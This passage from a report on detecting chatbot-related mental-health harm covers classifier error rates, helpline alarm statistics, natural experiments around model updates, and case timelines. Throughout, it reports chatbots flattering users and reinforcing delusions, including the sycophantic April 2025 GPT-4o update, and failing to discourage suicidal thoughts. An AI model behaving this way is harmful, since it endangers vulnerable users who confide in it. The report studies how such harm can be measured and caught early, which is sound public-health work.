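Most of the conversations counted in the broad 4.9% figure may have been flagged in error. When the researchers compared the classifier with human reviewers on 370 conversations, its specificity was 95%, so it would flag about 5% of conversations even if none of them concerned mental health. The specificity may have been higher in the full collection, since the accuracy figures imply that the classifier flagged about one in seven of the 370, far more than 4.9%. The published margin of error, 4.84% to 4.95%, covers only sampling error, so it makes the estimate look much more certain than it is. A public collection is also unlikely to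 contain many of the most private conversations.

McBain and colleagues recommend reporting separate figures for crisis conversations, requests for help framed in clinical terms, and broader emotional or personal conversations. This would help with early warning, because a combined figure could hide a small rise in crisis conversations among the much more common ones about stress or a breakup.

### What outsiders can collect

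Outsiders can measure use much more easily than distress. Sensor Tower, an app-tracking company, estimates that the average user opens the ChatGPT app about 13 times a month, according to EMARKETER's *Tomorrow's consumers are growing up on ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) introduces data on how often people with individual accounts use ChatGPT and for what. Such figures help to measure exposure, but app openings don't show whether someone is in crisis or just wants a recipe.

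App-store reviews and forum posts are dated and written in people's own words. *A bridge, not a destination* used YouTube comments to study what viewers think about AI mental-health support. Public comments can reveal a kind of harm nobody had thought to look for, but they come only from people who choose to write. A company can also change the model on its servers without releasing a new version of the app, so app reviewers may not know that anything has changed.

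Chat logs that users or their families hand over are the most informative. In *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports on an analysis of such logs, in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. Logs like these can show how a conversation went wrong and, if the messages are dated, when. Because the researchers study people already known to have had delusions, the logs don't measure how common the problem is. They also tend to surface late, as Sophie Rottenberg's and Juliana Peralta's did.

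### Who can see the companies' data

| Source | Who sees it | What it contains | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports under the EU's AI Act | The AI Office | Individual serious incidents | After the company learns of an incident |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | The commission | How companies measure harm to children and teenagers | A single inquiry |
| California's SB 243 | The state, then the public | Number of referrals to crisis services | Yearly, from July 2027 |
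| OpenAI's usage data | Anyone | Amount and type of use | When OpenAI updates it |
| OpenAI's October 2025 post | Anyone | Share of users who show distress | Once so far |

Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* describes a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into several chatbot companies. The EU's code of practice commits developers of the most capable models to collect and analyse data after release. But as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out, the code doesn't specify how to analyse the data, so two companies could both comply and produce figures that can't be compared. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers the enforcement of rules against illegal and prohibited content, and someone who confides suicidal thoughts to a chatbot hasn't necessarily broken any of those rules.

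None of these sources gives a health agency a daily count. The Youth AI Safety Institute notes that outsiders don't even know how many parents have linked accounts, how quickly alerts reach them or how often the system fails to send one.

Privacy is the most obvious objection to sharing more. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that people already read some ChatGPT users' prompts, including sensitive personal details, to help improve OpenAI's models. If users thought a government agency might read their conversations too, some would stop confiding in the chatbot, and the rate would fall for that reason alone.

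But the agency wouldn't need to read any conversations. It could receive daily counts for each country of active users, flagged users and users shown a crisis message, along with the versions of the chatbot and classifier in use. Anthropic has already studied emotional conversations using Clio, an automated tool designed to protect privacy. The agency could withhold very small counts because they might identify someone.

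The commercial and legal objections to publishing these signals are harder to answer. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) write in *AI and Suicide Prevention* that AI companies are developing safeguards largely in isolation, because legal sensitivity and competition limit what they share. OpenAI faces a group of mental-health lawsuits that a California court has combined into one proceeding. If the company published data showing that distress rose after an update, the data could become evidence against it.

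Publishing these rates can also bring bad publicity. OpenAI's October figures led to headlines about a million suicidal users, while companies that published no rates avoided them. Companies that do publish have an incentive to choose a narrow definition that makes their product look safer. A law requiring all large providers to publish rates using the same definition would reduce both problems, though regulators would still need to audit the classifiers.

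## How large a rise must be before an indicator shows it

Chatbot harm can add calls to a helpline without anyone noticing, because the number of calls already varies from week to week. Whether a rise is visible depends on its size compared with that variation. Statisticians usually measure the variation by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical week's count is from the average.

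### The three-standard-deviation rule

A simple rule is to raise an alarm when

count > average + 3 × standard deviation

If the counts follow a bell curve, chance alone will push them that high about once in 740 weeks.

Suppose a helpline gets 10,000 contacts in an average week, with a standard deviation of 300. A rise must exceed 900, or three standard deviations, to set off the alarm. About 40 of the contacts mention a chatbot, a share close to Childline's. If these quadruple to 160, the total rises by only 120, which is well within the normal weekly variation. Chatbot contacts would have to exceed 940 a week, more than 23 times their usual number, to set off the alarm.

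The rise is much easier to see in a separate count of tagged contacts. If contacts arrived independently of one another, the standard deviation would be about the square root of the average. For the total that would be 100, but the actual figure is 300. If the tagged series also varies three times as much as independent contacts would, its standard deviation is 3 × √40, or about 19, and the threshold is a rise of 57.

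| | All contacts | Tagged contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 10,000 | 40 |
| Standard deviation | 300 | 19 |
| Alarm above | 10,900 | 97 |
| After the fourfold rise | 10,120 | 160 |
| Rise in standard deviations | 0.4 | 6.3 |

The tagged series would very probably set off the alarm in the first week.

The figure of 19 may be too high. Much of the variation in the total could come from things that affect all contacts alike, such as holidays, and a 3% swing in 40 contacts is only about one contact. But a news story about chatbots could affect the tagged series far more than the total. A real helpline should therefore use its own past counts to measure the variation.

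Under the same assumption, small services can detect only large rises:

| Tagged contacts in a normal week | Alarm above | Rise needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38 | 3.8-fold |
| 40 | 97 | 2.4-fold |
| 160 | 274 | 1.7-fold |
| 640 | 868 | 1.4-fold |

Small helplines could detect smaller rises by pooling their counts, if they all tag contacts the same way. Even then, a rise that only just reaches the threshold has about an even chance of setting off the alarm in any one week, because random variation is about as likely to push the count below the threshold as above it.

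### Rises that build slowly

The three-standard-deviation rule judges each week separately, so it ignores the fact that the last eight weeks were all a little high. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up these small excesses. Each week the analyst works out how many standard deviations the count is above normal (*y*), subtracts an allowance of 0.5, and adds the result to the running total (*C*), which can't fall below zero:

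Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + yₜ − 0.5)

The alarm goes off when the total passes 5. In this example, the tagged series grows by four contacts a week from its normal level of 40, and random variation is left out:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged contacts | 44 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 60 | 64 | 68 | 72 | 76 |
| Standard deviations above normal | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
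| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.3 |

The CUSUM alarm goes off in week 9. The simple rule would have to wait until week 15, when contacts reach 100.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, compares how long the two methods take on average to detect a sudden rise that then lasts:

| Size of rise, in standard deviations | Simple rule | CUSUM |
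|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 weeks | 465 weeks |
| 0.5 | 155 weeks | 38 weeks |
| 1 | 44 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 2 | 6.3 weeks | 4.0 weeks |
| 3 | 2.0 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

Both versions also signal falls, so the simple rule gives a false alarm every 370 weeks here instead of every 740. CUSUM detects small rises much faster than the simple rule, but large ones slightly more slowly. An exponentially weighted moving average, which gives progressively less weight to earlier weeks, detects small rises about as well as CUSUM and large ones slightly better.

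Neither method would make the helpline's total a useful indicator. The fourfold rise in chatbot contacts is only 0.4 standard deviations of that total, so even CUSUM would need more than 38 weeks on average to detect it. The total's normal level would also have to stay the same throughout, which is rare for helplines. Contacts with 988 grew by 15% in a year, and the same growth on a line with 10,000 contacts a week would add 1,500 a week.

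### False alarms

Suppose an agency checks 50 series every week, perhaps five kinds of contact at each of ten helplines. It makes 50 × 52 = 2,600 checks a year. If each check has a 0.135% chance of a false alarm, the agency can expect three or four false alarms a year even if nothing has changed.

That assumes the counts follow a bell curve, but very high values are more common in small, irregular counts. English health agencies often use the negative binomial distribution for such counts. With an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 19, it gives about a 0.9% chance of a count above 97. Fifty series like this would produce about 23 false alarms a year.

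A lower threshold detects smaller rises but produces many more false alarms. At two standard deviations, even normally distributed data would produce 59 false alarms a year. Requiring two consecutive weeks above that threshold would cut this to one or two, if each week's variation is independent, but no alarm could then go off in the first week of a rise.

Health agencies face the problem of false alarms on a much larger scale. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* reports that England's service checks more than 12,000 series every day. If each series had a 0.135% chance of a false alarm per day, the service would get about 16 false alarms daily, and the real number is probably far higher. Staff therefore assess the alarms and act on only a small proportion of them.

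### The methods health agencies use

England's syndromic surveillance system generates daily alarms using RAMMIE ("rising activity, multilevel mixed effects, indicator emphasis"), which predicts each day's count from past data, allowing for the day of the week, the month and public holidays. *Retrospective observational study of emergency department syndromic surveillance data* describes its two thresholds. One, based on the previous two years, shows whether activity is unusual for the time of year, and the other, based on the previous two weeks, shows whether it has risen recently.

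English agencies also developed the Farrington Flexible method for weekly laboratory reports. It compares the latest count with similar weeks in earlier years, allows for a long-term trend, and gives past outbreaks less weight so that they don't make the next one look normal.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), which needs very little past data. According to *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data*, the C1 version of EARS raises an alarm when a count is three standard deviations above the average of the past seven days. C2 does the same but leaves the two most recent days out of the average, so the start of an outbreak doesn't immediately raise the baseline.

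Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues tested these methods on 16 types of simulated series with added outbreaks lasting about three weeks (*Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, 2019). The table gives the share of non-outbreak days on which each method raised an alarm.

| Method | Days with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| Farrington Flexible | 1.9% |
| EARS-NB | 3.1% |
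| RAMMIE | 4.7% |
| EARS-C1 | 7.8% |
| EARS-C2 | 16.6% |
| EARS-C3 | 18.8% |

RAMMIE typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier than Farrington Flexible and EARS-NB, and missed fewer of them. Farrington Flexible gave the fewest false alarms but was the most likely to miss a small outbreak. It was slow partly because the researchers adapted this weekly method to daily data by using seven-day totals, which dilute a sudden rise. C1 and C2 were the fastest but gave many more false alarms. Even RAMMIE's false alarm rate of 4.7% would produce more than 500 false alarms a day across 12,000 series, if real series behaved like the simulated ones.

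A helpline that has just started tagging contacts has no earlier years to compare with, so it would probably have to start with something like EARS. But a short baseline hides slow rises. In the example where contacts grow by four a week, the average of the previous seven weeks is always 16 below the current count, so the difference never reaches the threshold of 57. The helpline should also run a CUSUM against a fixed baseline from before the rise.

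### Growth in use

If an alarm uses a fixed baseline, growth in chatbot use can set it off even when the risk to each user hasn't changed. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users in January 2025 and about 850 million that December, according to figures cited in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. If the invented helpline's tagged contacts had grown at the same rate, they would have risen from 40 to 113 a week and set off the alarm.

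Noufaily and colleagues saw a similar effect in simulations. RAMMIE, which doesn't normally allow for a long-term trend, gave many more false alarms in some growing series until they added a trend term. But a trend term can also hide a real, steady increase in harm.

Dividing counts by exposure is better where exposure figures exist. *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems* explains that RAMMIE adjusts for the number of patients registered with GP practices or the total activity that day. For chatbots, the equivalent would be tagged contacts per million users, but companies release user numbers too rarely for a weekly series.

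Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate harm from exposure over full-year periods. They defined exposure as chatbot conversations in which Americans sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They classed these conversations as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, whether or not anyone was injured.

Their calculation starts with the number of weekly ChatGPT users. They assumed that 18% were American, and used OpenAI's share of web traffic to estimate the number of users across all chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then assumed that 0.15% of users had a relevant conversation each week, the rate OpenAI published in October 2025. They used OpenAI's test results to estimate that chatbots replied badly 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and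 8% after that.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

Total harm rose while harm per conversation fell, a combination Mengesha and colleagues call "mitigating". They allowed for true harm to be between half and twice their estimates, and for true exposure to differ from their estimates by a factor of up to 1.5 in either direction. Their method then gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 9.8% to "escalating" (both exposure and harm per conversation rising) and 31.6% to "unclassifiable". The "unclassifiable" weight is high partly because the method increases it when a trend's direction is uncertain. Without that adjustment, the same inputs give about an 82% chance that harm per conversation fell.

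This is less independent evidence than it seems, because the number of harmful conversations was calculated by multiplying the number of relevant ones by an assumed share of bad replies. Dividing harm by exposure therefore gives back that share. The apparent improvement depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models. Those tests used difficult conversations, so the 60% may be too high for ordinary ones. Mengesha and colleagues also applied the results to every other company's chatbots, including character apps popular with teenagers, which may behave quite differently.

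A weekly indicator could also show a peak and fall within 2025, while a comparison of the two years' totals shows only an increase. Under the same assumptions, there were about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). In between, the figure would have risen to roughly 150,000 in July 2025, then dropped sharply when OpenAI released a new model. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and reversal within a year.

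For investment scams that use deepfakes, they could not estimate exposure well enough to say whether each attempt had become more or less harmful.

### Product changes with a known date

A Granger test can show that calls help to predict harm, but growth in use or a news story may be driving both. Sudden product changes give stronger evidence about cause, especially if they affect some people and not others. Researchers can then use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected one:

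effect = (after − before, affected group) − (after − before, comparison group)

The main assumption is that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

*Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) shows how much a comparison group can matter. Visits from ChatGPT to web pages optimised for chatbots grew 6.1-fold between January and May 2026. But visits to the other pages grew 3.5-fold as ChatGPT sent more people everywhere, so the optimised pages grew only 1.75 times as much. Even this figure is uncertain, because the two groups had already diverged between July and December 2025, when visits fell by about a third on the optimised pages and about two thirds on the others.

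Knowing the date of a change in advance also makes smaller effects detectable. Suppose an affected group and a comparison group each produce 40 tagged contacts a week, with a standard deviation of 19. If the analyst averages the eight weeks before the change and the eight weeks after it, a difference of about 26 contacts a week between the two groups' changes would be statistically significant. The threshold for an alarm in a single week is 57. Averaging reduces the noise, and a single planned test can use a less strict threshold than an alarm checked 52 times a year. The calculation assumes that each week's variation is independent, and the result isn't available until two months after the change.

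#### Model updates

In February 2023, the AI companion app Replika stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic role-play. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) studied 12,793 posts in Reddit communities about the app. Mental health was the subject of 0.13% of posts before the update (about four posts) and 0.65% after it (about 63).

The researchers also found that the share of posts that were negative rose by 11 percentage points after the update. It fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022 and by four points after another Replika update, so a seasonal effect or a general dislike of updates is unlikely to explain the rise. These comparisons don't rule out a reaction to other news. An Italian regulator ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data on the same day that the researchers used as the date of the update.

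Researchers can study several dates on which ChatGPT changed. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) lists an update to the GPT-4o model in April 2025, which OpenAI reversed because it flattered users too much, and the model's removal and return that August. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) examined a Reddit community for people with AI partners around the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It used an interrupted time series, which estimates whether a series jumps at a given date and whether its slope changes afterwards. Without a comparison group, this method can't separate the effect of the release from the effects of other events that week.

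If a ChatGPT update reaches all users at once, helpline contacts about other chatbots could serve as the comparison. A jump in contacts that mention ChatGPT, with no change in those that mention Gemini, would suggest that the update was the cause. This works only if helplines record the product correctly, and some callers may use "ChatGPT" to mean any chatbot.

#### Outages and suspensions

In June 2026, a US export-control order made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 programmers who had used it with 8,908 who had used only other models. The share of the first group's code submissions that named Fable 5 fell from 82.3% to 0.9%. The share of their submissions accepted into a project within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with the model than without it (95% range −1.4 to 4.3).

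Hua also ran a placebo test, comparing the suspension with the weeks before Fable 5 existed. The programmers lacked the model in both periods, so there should have been no difference, but the estimate was −2.6 points. That difference could be due to chance, but it is larger than the measured effect of the model, which shows how hard it is to detect a small effect even with a good design.

The study measured productivity, but the same design could measure harm. A real effect should stop when a model disappears and resume when it comes back, a pattern few other causes would produce. However, most of the programmers switched to another Claude model, and people who confide in a chatbot might do the same. The comparison would then show the difference between two chatbots rather than the effect of having one.

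Ordinary outages are more common but last only hours. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) used ChatGPT outages to study learning, counting how many minutes of each student's working time fell during an outage. An outage that short wouldn't undo a delusion built up over months. But if calls to a crisis line rose whenever ChatGPT went down, that would suggest some people use it in place of the helpline.

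Many people also get around longer bans. *Beyond Code* (2025), which studied Italy's ChatGPT ban, notes that people could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network. If 30% of users did so, the measured effect would be 70% of the true one.

#### Age restrictions

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Researchers could compare helpline contacts about the app from 16- and 17-year-olds with those from 18- and 19-year-olds, before and after the change.

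Such a comparison would probably underestimate any effect because young people can easily sign up with a false age, as *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes. The restriction could also cause distress. A user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) had relied on an AI companion app to manage their mental health and lost access because of their age. Contacts might therefore rise for a few weeks even if the restriction prevented harm later, so the analysis should cover several months. The company acted amid lawsuits, so news coverage could have prompted calls from teenagers and their parents at the same time.

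#### Staggered launches

A company can avoid much of this by releasing a product in some places before others. Change.org, a petition website, gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before those in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used Australia as the comparison. It measured the effect of having access to the tool, since the researchers could not reliably tell who had used it. Helpline researchers could also measure the effect of access, since they would have the same problem. The comparison country must have a similar helpline and enough tagged contacts to show a change.

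If a launch reaches all of a company's users at once, researchers can sometimes compare them with a rival's users. *Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities* (2026) compared a Chinese platform that added an AI agent with another platform that had none. Administrators had set the launch date in advance, so it was not a response to the counsellors' behaviour.

Researchers can also compare places that the same change affects to different degrees. Before 988 launched in July 2022, some American states left far more of their crisis calls unanswered than others, so they had more to gain. *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* found that these states then answered more calls but had no detectable fall in suicides. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even a modest short-term reduction. A large change in helpline activity can therefore occur without a measurable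 change in deaths, even when researchers know when and where the activity changed.

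## Mental-health crises: the order in which signals appear

When a user gradually becomes delusional, the first signs usually appear in the chatbot company's records. Relatives tend to notice next, and the case may later reach a clinic, a newspaper and an incident database, often months apart. Suicidal crises can develop much faster, and some people in crisis tell only the chatbot.

### From heavy use to a database entry

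| Step | Who leaves a trace | What the trace is |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | The user | Long or late-night sessions in the company's records |
| Symptoms | The user | Messages and searches about the belief |
| Alarm at home | A partner or parent | Searches, forum posts, complaints to the company |
| Seeking help | A relative or the user | A helpline contact, an emergency visit, a clinical note |
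| Publicity | A relative, lawyer, clinician or journalist | A lawsuit or news story |
| Formal record | Database editors or software | A database entry |

A case from London shows how far apart these steps can be. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to an emergency department after seven days of insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. When her parents confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages exchanged with a chatbot, which had suggested that she had supernatural powers. The messages went back three months, so the chatbot company had about 12 weeks of messages before the symptoms that took her to hospital began.

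Before her parents found the messages, they could have told a helpline about a sleepless, confused child but not about a chatbot, so a count of contacts tagged as chatbot-related would have missed their call. The chatbot was only one possible influence. The girl had a family history of mood disorders, had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks and probably had a viral infection. Her doctors eventually diagnosed bipolar disorder.

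The steps don't always come in this order. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who was already being treated for psychosis. He had improved little after six weeks, when his parents described his growing secrecy and the evenings he spent alone with an AI system. His clinicians knew about the illness before they knew about the AI use, so a search of his early notes might have found no mention of AI.

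The speed varies too. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, sometimes after a period of compulsive use, poor sleep and withdrawal from other people. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* cites a review of 36 cases reported in the media, in which the harm followed chatbot use lasting from less than 48 hours to months. A weekly count of long sessions might give some warning of the slow cases, but none of the fast ones.

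Reports from relatives matter because people with delusions often don't recognise that they are ill. In March 2025, a mother in Utah complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that ChatGPT was telling her son not to take his prescribed medication and that his parents were dangerous. She had looked for a phone number for OpenAI and found none. Her son apparently believed the chatbot, so he would have been unlikely to complain himself.

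Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* reports that her complaint was among 93 about ChatGPT that the commission released to a news site. An official complaint is a formal incident report, so the formal report came early in this case. But Gizmodo published it only after the release of GPT-5 on 7 August, at least 129 days after the complaint. This section therefore measures a signal's lead over reporting up to the first report the public could see.

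### Three sets of cases

Researchers have published three collections of cases large enough to provide some evidence about timing. One comes from an online form run by the Human Line Project, a support group that Etienne Brisson, a Canadian, founded after someone close to him became delusional while using ChatGPT. The other two come from clinical notes at the public psychiatric service of Central Denmark and at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

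| | Human Line Project | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who described the cases | Users and relatives | Clinicians | Clinicians |
| Period covered | August 2025 to February 2026 | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients searched | – | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Possible cases | 185 | 38 | 28 |
| Cases involving delusions | 102 | 11 | 28 |

#### The Human Line Project

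Users wrote 95 of the 185 accounts, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the other 90. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* reports that 60% of the second-hand accounts described a loss of insight, compared with 22% of the first-hand ones. One would expect this difference because people who still believe their delusions are unlikely to fill in a form about them, although relatives may also report the more severe cases. The second-hand accounts also included a date for the start of the harm more often, in 53 of 90 cases compared with 33 of 95 for the first-hand accounts.

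Most of these 86 dates fall in the second and third quarters of 2025, but the timing of the survey, rather than a wave of harm, could explain much of this cluster. Symptoms had lasted a median of four months in the 84 accounts that gave a duration. The accounts arrived between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026, so if everyone had filled in the form exactly four months after the harm began, every start date would fall between 7 April and 2 October 2025. That is almost the same two quarters, and it would be true even if the risk had been constant for years. Real delays vary, which would spread the dates out, but a cluster would remain.

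Publicity also affects who reports. The Pulitzer Center describes a man who became psychotic while talking to the chatbot Grok, recovered, and found the group months later through a news article. By May 2026 the group had 414 cases from 31 countries, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading*. That total partly measures how well known the group has become. Nobody verified the accounts or diagnoses in the study, and the researchers describe their findings as preliminary.

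#### Central Denmark

The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues searched more than 10 million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. They read these and judged that chatbots had possibly harmed 38 of the patients (30%). Others had used chatbots for company, to understand their symptoms or for practical tasks. A hospital that only counted mentions of chatbots would therefore count mostly patients with no sign of harm.

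Mentions of chatbots increased over time. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the increase in harmful cases to staff becoming more aware of chatbots, but also thinks the study found only a small share of the harmful cases. Both are plausible, because clinicians didn't routinely ask patients about chatbots.

#### Vanderbilt

The Vanderbilt researchers looked only at patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder and counted those whose chatbot use had apparently made their psychosis worse. Of these 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and had set off new symptoms in only three who were previously healthy.

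*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* reports that clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. About 57% of the study period fell after that date, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases there. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be due to the sevenfold growth in American chatbot users that Mengesha and colleagues estimated for 2024 and 2025. The notes named ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases, so some of the 24 may have involved other chatbots.

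After GPT-4o's release, Vanderbilt recorded about one case a month. If cases occur independently, the three-standard-deviation rule would raise an alarm only at five cases in a month. Fifty similar centres would together record about 50 a month, and a rise to 72 would raise an alarm. Clinical notes could therefore become a useful outcome series if many hospitals searched them in the same way, but one hospital's notes can reveal only a very large change.

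Asking clinicians may be quicker. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences to The New York Times for a January 2026 article, over eight months before the Vanderbilt study came out. One of them, a Vanderbilt psychologist, had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*. Surveying the same clinicians every month could provide a rough time series, although their awareness of the problem would still affect the results.

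### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users, about 500 million people a week at the time. It was noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version also fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

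Users complained straight away. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the update was a mistake and changed the chatbot's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, and the restoration took about a day. VentureBeat (2025) reported on 30 April that the chatbot had supported "outright delusions".

Reports of people coming to harm appeared later. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a surge in news coverage around June. Monthly views of an article by Østergaard, who had warned about such delusions in 2023, rose from about 100 in May to more than 1,300 in June. Many of the readers had probably just seen the news. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Wave of Psychosis and Mental Health Crises* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor dated 12 August, mentions at least 12 hospitalisations.

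| Date | Event | Days after the update |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Puzzling emails reach OpenAI; the mother in Utah complains | At least 25 days before |
| 25 April | OpenAI completes the release; users complain | 0 |
| 27 April | OpenAI changes the chatbot's instructions | 2 |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts to withdraw the update | 3 |
| 30 April | Press reports say the chatbot supported delusions | 5 |
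| June | News coverage of users' delusions surges | 37 to 66 |
| 12 June | The Danish clinical notes end | 48 |
| 7 August | The Human Line Project data begin; OpenAI releases GPT-5 | 104 |
| 12 August | OECD entry | 109 |
| 26 August | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | 123 |
| 20 November | The Danish study appears as a preprint | 209 |
| 7 October 2026 | The Vanderbilt study appears | 530 |

The mother in Utah complained at least 134 days before the OECD entry, and OpenAI acted on users' complaints 107 days before it. If the OECD has an earlier entry on the same problem, these gaps are shorter. The Danish study used notes written no later than 12 June, two months before the OECD entry, but its results became public 100 days after the entry.

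The early complaints were mostly that ChatGPT was irritating. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. User complaints can therefore reveal a change in the chatbot's behaviour within hours but give little indication of how many people it harms.

### Why the update can't be shown to have caused the cases

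The first signs of harm came before the 25 April update. Gizmodo published three complaints from April, and all of them describe events that began before that date. In one, a user in Washington state dated a distressing 57-minute conversation to 11 April. Raine, whose death was the subject of the summer's most prominent lawsuit, died the same day.

Withdrawing the update didn't end the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was referring to more than one recent update when he called ChatGPT "too sycophant-y". The March version remained the default for about 100 days, until GPT-5 replaced it in August. An analyst who compared data from May with data from late April would therefore be comparing two sycophantic versions of the chatbot.

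In April, OpenAI had also given ChatGPT a memory that carried over between conversations. In *Support Group Launches for People Suffering "AI Psychosis"*, members of the group told Dupré that many cases started or got worse in late April and early May, which they linked to the memory feature. The dates fit the sycophantic update just as well. Members also shared news articles and compared their stories, which could have made their memories of the dates more alike.

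Even if the dates were reliable, they would be too coarse to link harm to the update, because the Human Line Project's data give only the month in which the harm began and the update lasted about four days. The median user in that study had been using chatbots for a year. ChatGPT was also gaining users quickly, and everyone received the update at nearly the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, concludes that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused someone's delusions.

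OpenAI had the means for a much better test, because before the release it ran an A/B test in which some users got the new version and others kept the old one. Those with the new version liked its answers and were more likely to come back every day. OpenAI counted this as success, although coming back more often can be an early sign of harm in a vulnerable user. The company released the new version even though some expert testers thought it felt "slightly off".

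If OpenAI had also measured signs of psychosis or mania, it could have compared the two groups. News coverage and growth in use would have affected both alike. If 0.07% of users normally show such signs in a week, the rate OpenAI later published, it would have needed about 34,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Detecting a 20% rise would have taken about 600,000 in each. The test might also have needed to run for longer than usual, because delusions can take weeks to develop.

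### Suicidal crises and people who tell only the chatbot

A suicidal crisis can become fatal within hours, which leaves little time for a relative to notice or for a weekly count to rise. But the chat log may show warning signs before a death that seems sudden to the family. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, at most six weeks before he died, though other accounts say he began months before.

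Sophie Rottenberg, who told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, left a log of nearly 1,800 pages, according to NPR. Her therapist could not have recorded those thoughts, and her parents, who knew only that she was anxious and depressed, had no reason to search for help with a suicidal daughter. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. For someone like her, OpenAI's records may be the only early signal.

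Such people are also largely missing from the data sets. All four suicides in the Human Line Project study were reported second-hand, because someone else has to report a death. The Danish researchers found six patients with possible chatbot-related suicidality or self-harm only because those patients had told a clinician about the chatbot.

A rise in a company's weekly count of suicidal conversations can help protect later users, for example if a new version of the chatbot has started to give worse replies. It comes too late to help the people whose messages were counted, who need a safe reply during the conversation and perhaps a call from someone who can help.

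### Estimated lead times

The estimates below are rough calculations rather than measurements. They start from the first trace a person leaves and subtract the time an analyst needs to receive the data and detect a rise:

lead over harm = time from first trace to harm − time to process and detect

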